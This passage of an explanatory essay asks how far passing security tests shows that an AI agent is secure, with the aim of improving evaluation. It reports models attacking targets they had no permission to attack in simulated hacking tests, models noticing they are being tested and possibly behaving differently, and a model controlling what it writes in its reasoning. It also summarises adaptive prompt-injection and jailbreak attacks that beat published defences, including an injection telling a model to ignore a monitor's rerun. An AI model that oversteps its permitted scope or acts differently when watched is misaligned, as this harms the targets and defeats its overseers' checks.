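Even if the lawyers are right, a company must have the required test results when it puts a model on the market. But the Act might not govern how safely the company ran those tests. That would be a serious gap, because testing a capable agent can harm outsiders even if the company never releases the model. Other laws, including those against hacking, would still apply.

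### Who should choose the limit?

There are good reasons not to put a single number in a law or standard. The 1% limit for the invoice assistant, for example, was low enough only because of the second control. The law would also have to specify the attacks, and attackers change their methods faster than legislators can revise a list. The delays to the EU's standards suggest that such a list would be hard to keep current.

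But an organisation that chooses its own limit can also make the test easy. Suppose two companies sell recruitment assistants, and both set a limit of 1%. One replays 20 old injections, and the other runs 300 new ones with several attempts at each. If no attack succeeds, both can report a rate of zero, although the upper bounds on the true rates are 14% and 1%, and these don't account for the first company's weaker attacks. A customer who learns only that both assistants passed can't tell that one was tested much less thoroughly.

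Standards could solve much of this problem by specifying the test method and letting each company set its own limit. They could require a minimum set of attack channels, a minimum attacker effort and 95% confidence, and make companies publish their limit before the test and the result afterwards. Under such a standard, the first company's 20 old injections would be far too few.

As with waivers, leaving the decision to the organisation makes most sense when the organisation bears the losses. Where other people would be harmed, such as job applicants or the victims of a weapon, regulators should set a minimum that no company can relax. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard shows that such a minimum can be written down and tested, at least for jailbreaks.

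## Whether a pass shows that a system is secure

A company that releases a system because it passed its security tests is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The suite covers the attacks that will come.
2. The test attackers try as hard as real ones.
3. The tested system is the one people will use.
4. The model behaves in tests as it does in use.
5. The limits match the harm that would be tolerable.

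If all five premises are true, the judge was accurate, and the team ran enough trials, a system that passed is acceptably secure. If a premise is false, the system may still be secure, but the pass doesn't show it. No test can check the fifth premise, because it depends on a forecast and a value judgement, such as the invoice company's decision that five thefts a year are tolerable. Researchers have tested the other four.

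### Whether the suite covers the attacks that will come

The clearest evidence on coverage comes from a January 2025 experiment by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how its staff used AgentDojo to attack an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models, and far better than the version before it. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time.

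Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then measured them on tasks they had set aside, to check that the attacks worked beyond the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and Slack service without being adapted to those settings.

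The model was the same in both measurements, so the difference came from the attacks. A developer with a limit of 15% would have passed this agent on the old attacks and failed it by a wide margin on the new ones. The model was more secure than its predecessor against the old attacks, which makes it more tempting to conclude wrongly that it is secure.

A test suite can also leave out goals an attacker might have. CAISI added attacks to AgentDojo that included stealing data in bulk, running a malicious program, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet, and the agent often carried them out. The average success rate across five goals was 57%, but this average gave sending a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as running the malicious program, which was dangerous and succeeded more often than average.

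A test suite may only need to be representative, because a model trained on varied attacks may learn to resist new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers some support for this. Half of the attacks in each of its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, and GPT-6 Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the attacks, depending on the subject. But OpenAI chose the attackers for both training and testing, and an outsider's methods may not resemble either set.

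A better reply is that tests can cover some parts of a system, such as link filters and tool permissions, almost completely. The first premise can be true or nearly true for those parts, but it can't be true for a model that reads free text.

### Whether the test attackers try hard enough

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection hold up when attackers try harder. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

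The researchers used four methods of attack, all of which repeat the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring the results, selecting the best and updating the approach. The first used the model's parameters to estimate which words to change. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. In the third, a language model altered the most successful attacks of each round. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

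The table shows the highest success rate they reported for an automated attack on each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
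| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Filter inputs or outputs | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

AgentDojo's own static attacks succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Information about how a defence worked helped the automated search but wasn't essential. Against MELON, the search reached 76% without any such information. With full information, it found attacks that included an instruction to ignore them during the second run, and the rate rose to 95%.

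These percentages don't rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one on benchmarks suited to it. The sample is also biased, since researchers seldom publish a defence that fails its own tests. We therefore can't use the study to estimate what share of all systems that pass static tests are insecure. The study does show that a system can score almost perfectly against static attacks and still have almost no protection against a determined attacker.

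Real attackers, however, don't have unlimited resources. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would take. Their search also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which most products don't reveal. If a company's likely attackers are amateurs with little computing power, a test with modest resources may be hard enough.

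UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as what a similar model would give without safeguards. But some jailbreaks took much longer to find than others. An expert needed 10 minutes to get biological-weapons help from one model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get it from another released six months later.

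The time needed to find a jailbreak depended heavily on the developer, the subject and the kind of access. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, UK AISI's Xander Davies said it ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across the latest models from different developers. Jailbreaks for subjects other than biology were often much easier to find. Models with downloadable parameters were particularly hard to protect.

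Results from 2026 don't clearly depart from this pattern. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It then found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. Defenders did best with GPT-6 Astra, on which four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

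The seven hours the expert needed to jailbreak the later model are an obstacle for someone acting on impulse, but not for a criminal group. They are also only the time it takes to find the jailbreak the first time. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier model because the weakness was already public. UK AISI expects novices to take far longer than experts to develop such an attack, but novices can skip that work if they can copy a finished one.

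Attackers can also repeat the same attack. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A company can't make the second premise true for every possible attacker, but it can state how much effort its test attackers made and argue that the attackers in its threat model would make less.

### Whether the tested system is the deployed one

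The third premise fails if anything important differs between the test and the product. OpenAI's published results show that a single difference can have a large effect. The table compares the same models in two settings. Unauthorised transactions were purchases and similar actions that a simulated office task could lead the model to take without permission, with no attacker involved. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user first. Daybreak Blue is a type of access for approved security professionals.

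| Model | Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unauthorised transactions | 7.4% with the confirmation policy | 38.0% without it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised transactions | 4.3% with the confirmation policy | 6.8% without it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Requests for proof-of-concept exploits completed | 5% with standard access | 90% with Daybreak Blue |
| GPT-6 Astra | Requests for proof-of-concept exploits completed | 2.4% with standard access | 92% with Daybreak Blue |

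The change in access is deliberate, since defenders need working exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. But a company that bought Daybreak access and quoted the refusal rate for standard access would badly misstate how often its model refuses requests. The confirmation policy is easier to remove by accident because it's only text. A developer who replaced it while rewriting the agent's instructions could make GPT-5.6 Sol five times as likely to carry out an unauthorised transaction.

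Safeguards can also vary with how people reach the model. OpenAI runs a monitor that can pause a GPT-6 Astra conversation when the model seems to be acting outside its instructions. The monitor doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, it can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation automatically. A pass in ChatGPT that depended on the pause therefore wouldn't show that a product built on those requests is secure.

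Public cases in which a later change undid a tested property are hard to find, perhaps because companies have little reason to publish them. The closest case is GPT-5.5. After UK AISI reported its six-hour jailbreak, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem then kept the institute from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. The updates may well have made the model safer, but the institute had tested safeguards that OpenAI later changed.

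A test can have the wrong settings. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on a set of health questions, nearly three weeks after releasing them, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Nothing suggests that its security results had the same problem, but a small company should expect to make similar mistakes if one can get into one of the most closely read documents in the industry.

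Still, the third premise is mostly a matter of careful engineering. A release gate that checks hashes can verify most of it, but not for rented models or documents that arrive after release. Even so, developers can come closer to guaranteeing this premise than any other.

### Whether the model behaves in tests as it does in use

Unlike ordinary software, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested without having been programmed to do so. The clues in a simulated company might include an oddly tidy inbox or a convenient opportunity to misbehave. When a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness.

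Recent system cards often report that models show awareness of being tested. In tests by Apollo Research, 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples showed this awareness, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate rose to 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about the model in either direction, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

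Rates of verbalised awareness are hard to interpret. In the previous system card, Apollo found it in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that the lower figure could mean either that the model noticed it was being tested less often, or that it noticed as often but wrote it down less. Models can also guess wrong about what is being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completely misunderstood what the test was measuring in about 70% of samples.

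The effect on a measured rate depends on what the model does when it suspects a test. If a is the share of trials in which it does:

measured rate = (1 − a) × rate when unaware + a × rate when aware

Suppose a model suspects a test in half of the trials and always behaves well in those. A measured failure rate of 1% then means a rate of 2% when it suspects nothing. If it never fails in 300 trials, only 150 of them are informative, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. Corrections of this size would be tolerable, but nobody knows how often a model suspects a test, because it may recognise one without writing anything about it.

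Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. UK AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that nothing was real, the test overstates the danger. UK AISI couldn't tell whether this was the case and was running further experiments.

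In another, more disputed test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the setup is contrived and that, in at least half of the runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

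The objection weakens the result but doesn't fully account for it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning of this kind was mostly about whether the task was meant to be impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the planted target. Suspicion didn't stop GPT-5.6 Sol from attacking, but it may have restrained GPT-6 Astra, and a score of zero doesn't show whether it did. OpenAI says researchers can treat tests with this kind of reasoning much like tests the model saw during training.

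The most promising remedy is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding assistant, had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them with simulated tools, and looked for serious misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its runs, far less than in Apollo's tests. It received 34 serious flags, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

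That is a good check, but it only removes awareness that the models put into words. GPT-6 Astra is also much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When asked to follow rules such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length samples, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The absence of suspicion in its written reasoning is therefore less reassuring, though this doesn't mean that it hides its suspicions.

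Most of this evidence comes from tests where nobody attacks the model, and awareness of being tested may matter less when the question is whether an injection can fool it. But a model could still resist a planted email only because it suspects a test. Only the parts of a system that aren't models avoid this problem. A permission check, for example, will block a forged refund both in a test and in use, regardless of what the model that requested it suspected.

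### What passing tests are good for

Despite these objections, a fixed suite is good at detecting when a new version has become worse. OpenAI ran known jailbreaks on GPT-5.2 Instant and found that it did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. Some of the errors turned out to be the judge's, so the suite hadn't measured the decline precisely, but the developers had learned from it where to look. OpenAI had also removed examples that all its models handled safely, which makes a suite more sensitive to changes between versions.

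Suites also allow comparisons, although the size of a difference is less reliable than its direction. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, the attack success rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. The security company Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks and measures, so their figures wouldn't be expected to match. GPT-6 Astra did better in both, so it is probably the more resistant model.

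Comparing models on a fixed set of attacks can be unfair to the older one. On OpenAI's set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%, but OpenAI's attacker models had written these jailbreaks to beat earlier GPT models. An old model will do badly on attacks that were collected because they work on it, even if the new model has different weaknesses. A fairer comparison would give attackers the same time with each model.

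Finally, testing can make attacks take more effort. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one GPU for 80 years. It tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after OpenAI improved them, it never succeeded.

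The 0% is for one attack, which OpenAI had seen before fixing the system. An attacker now has to find another, which takes work. Over many rounds, this may partly explain why UK AISI's experts went from needing 10 minutes to needing seven hours. UK AISI credits both extra layers of safeguards and greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from testing. Smarter models alone don't explain the improvement, since differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

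### Automated tests and human red teams

Three sets of results allow some comparison between software and people.

| Target | Automated attacks | Attacks involving people |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defences tested by Nasr and colleagues | 69% success | 100% success for the participants as a group |
| GPT-5.6 | Best jailbreak found succeeded 10.0% of the time, and 0% after fixes | UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch |
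| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI found new jailbreaks and added protections against them | Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria |

The first row is the closest to a direct comparison between people and an automated attack, and the people did better despite having only limited information and feedback. But the group of more than 500 people succeeded if any one of them did, while the automated figure comes from a single search method. The result therefore shows that a large group can find attacks that one program misses, but not that a typical red-teamer is better than the program.

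After 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching on GPT-5.6, a few experts still found universal jailbreaks, sometimes within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and fixed them before release, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones, according to Penligent. A company that relied on its automated results alone would have greatly overestimated its safeguards.

With GPT-6 Astra, the automated searches did better than the outside companies, helped by access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. The companies saw only which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. Their attacks also had to leave the model's hacking ability largely intact to count as severe, and they used automated tools alongside human experts. The result suggests that access can matter as much as who is attacking, but it isn't evidence that software is now better than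 people at finding attacks.

The division between human and automated testing is becoming less clear. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. People invented the method, and software can now repeat it. Similarly, in CAISI's experiment, red-teamers wrote the attacks and AgentDojo ran them on hundreds of cases. A team that can afford both should use people to find new kinds of attack and software to repeat them on each version. A team that can afford only one should choose based on what it doesn't yet know, starting with people for a new product and with an automated suite for one that changes every day.

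### The conclusion that survives

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If a tester can reproduce a harmful attack on the deployed system, the system is vulnerable, even if the suite left out other attacks. A pass only means that the testers didn't find such an attack. Nasr and colleagues say that a test of a defence can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how often an insecure system would also pass. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its system is secure, and a secure system would pass 95% of the time. If an insecure system would pass a suite of old attacks 80% of the time, then after a pass:

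chance that the system is secure = (0.5 × 95%) ÷ (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80%) ≈ 54%

The pass has hardly changed the probability that the system is secure. If a harder test with adaptive attackers passed only 20% of insecure systems, the same calculation would give 83%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why adding more old attacks to a suite is often less useful than hiring one good attacker. The company should care about how likely the test is to catch an insecure system, which it can measure by deliberately weakening a safeguard and checking whether the test detects the change.

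A pass supports a narrower conclusion than "the system is secure". For the invoice assistant, the conclusion would be roughly that this exact version, under test conditions, let through no more than 1% of attacks like those in the suite when attackers had ten attempts to revise each one. The company can also say whether this version did better or worse than the last one on the same attacks.

The objections don't defeat this claim because it doesn't depend on the first four premises. It specifies the attacks, effort, version and conditions, and doesn't require them to match the real world. It's enough to justify releasing the assistant if another control will catch most fraudulent changes and the company can reverse a payment, but not to justify giving the assistant sole control of the company's bank account.
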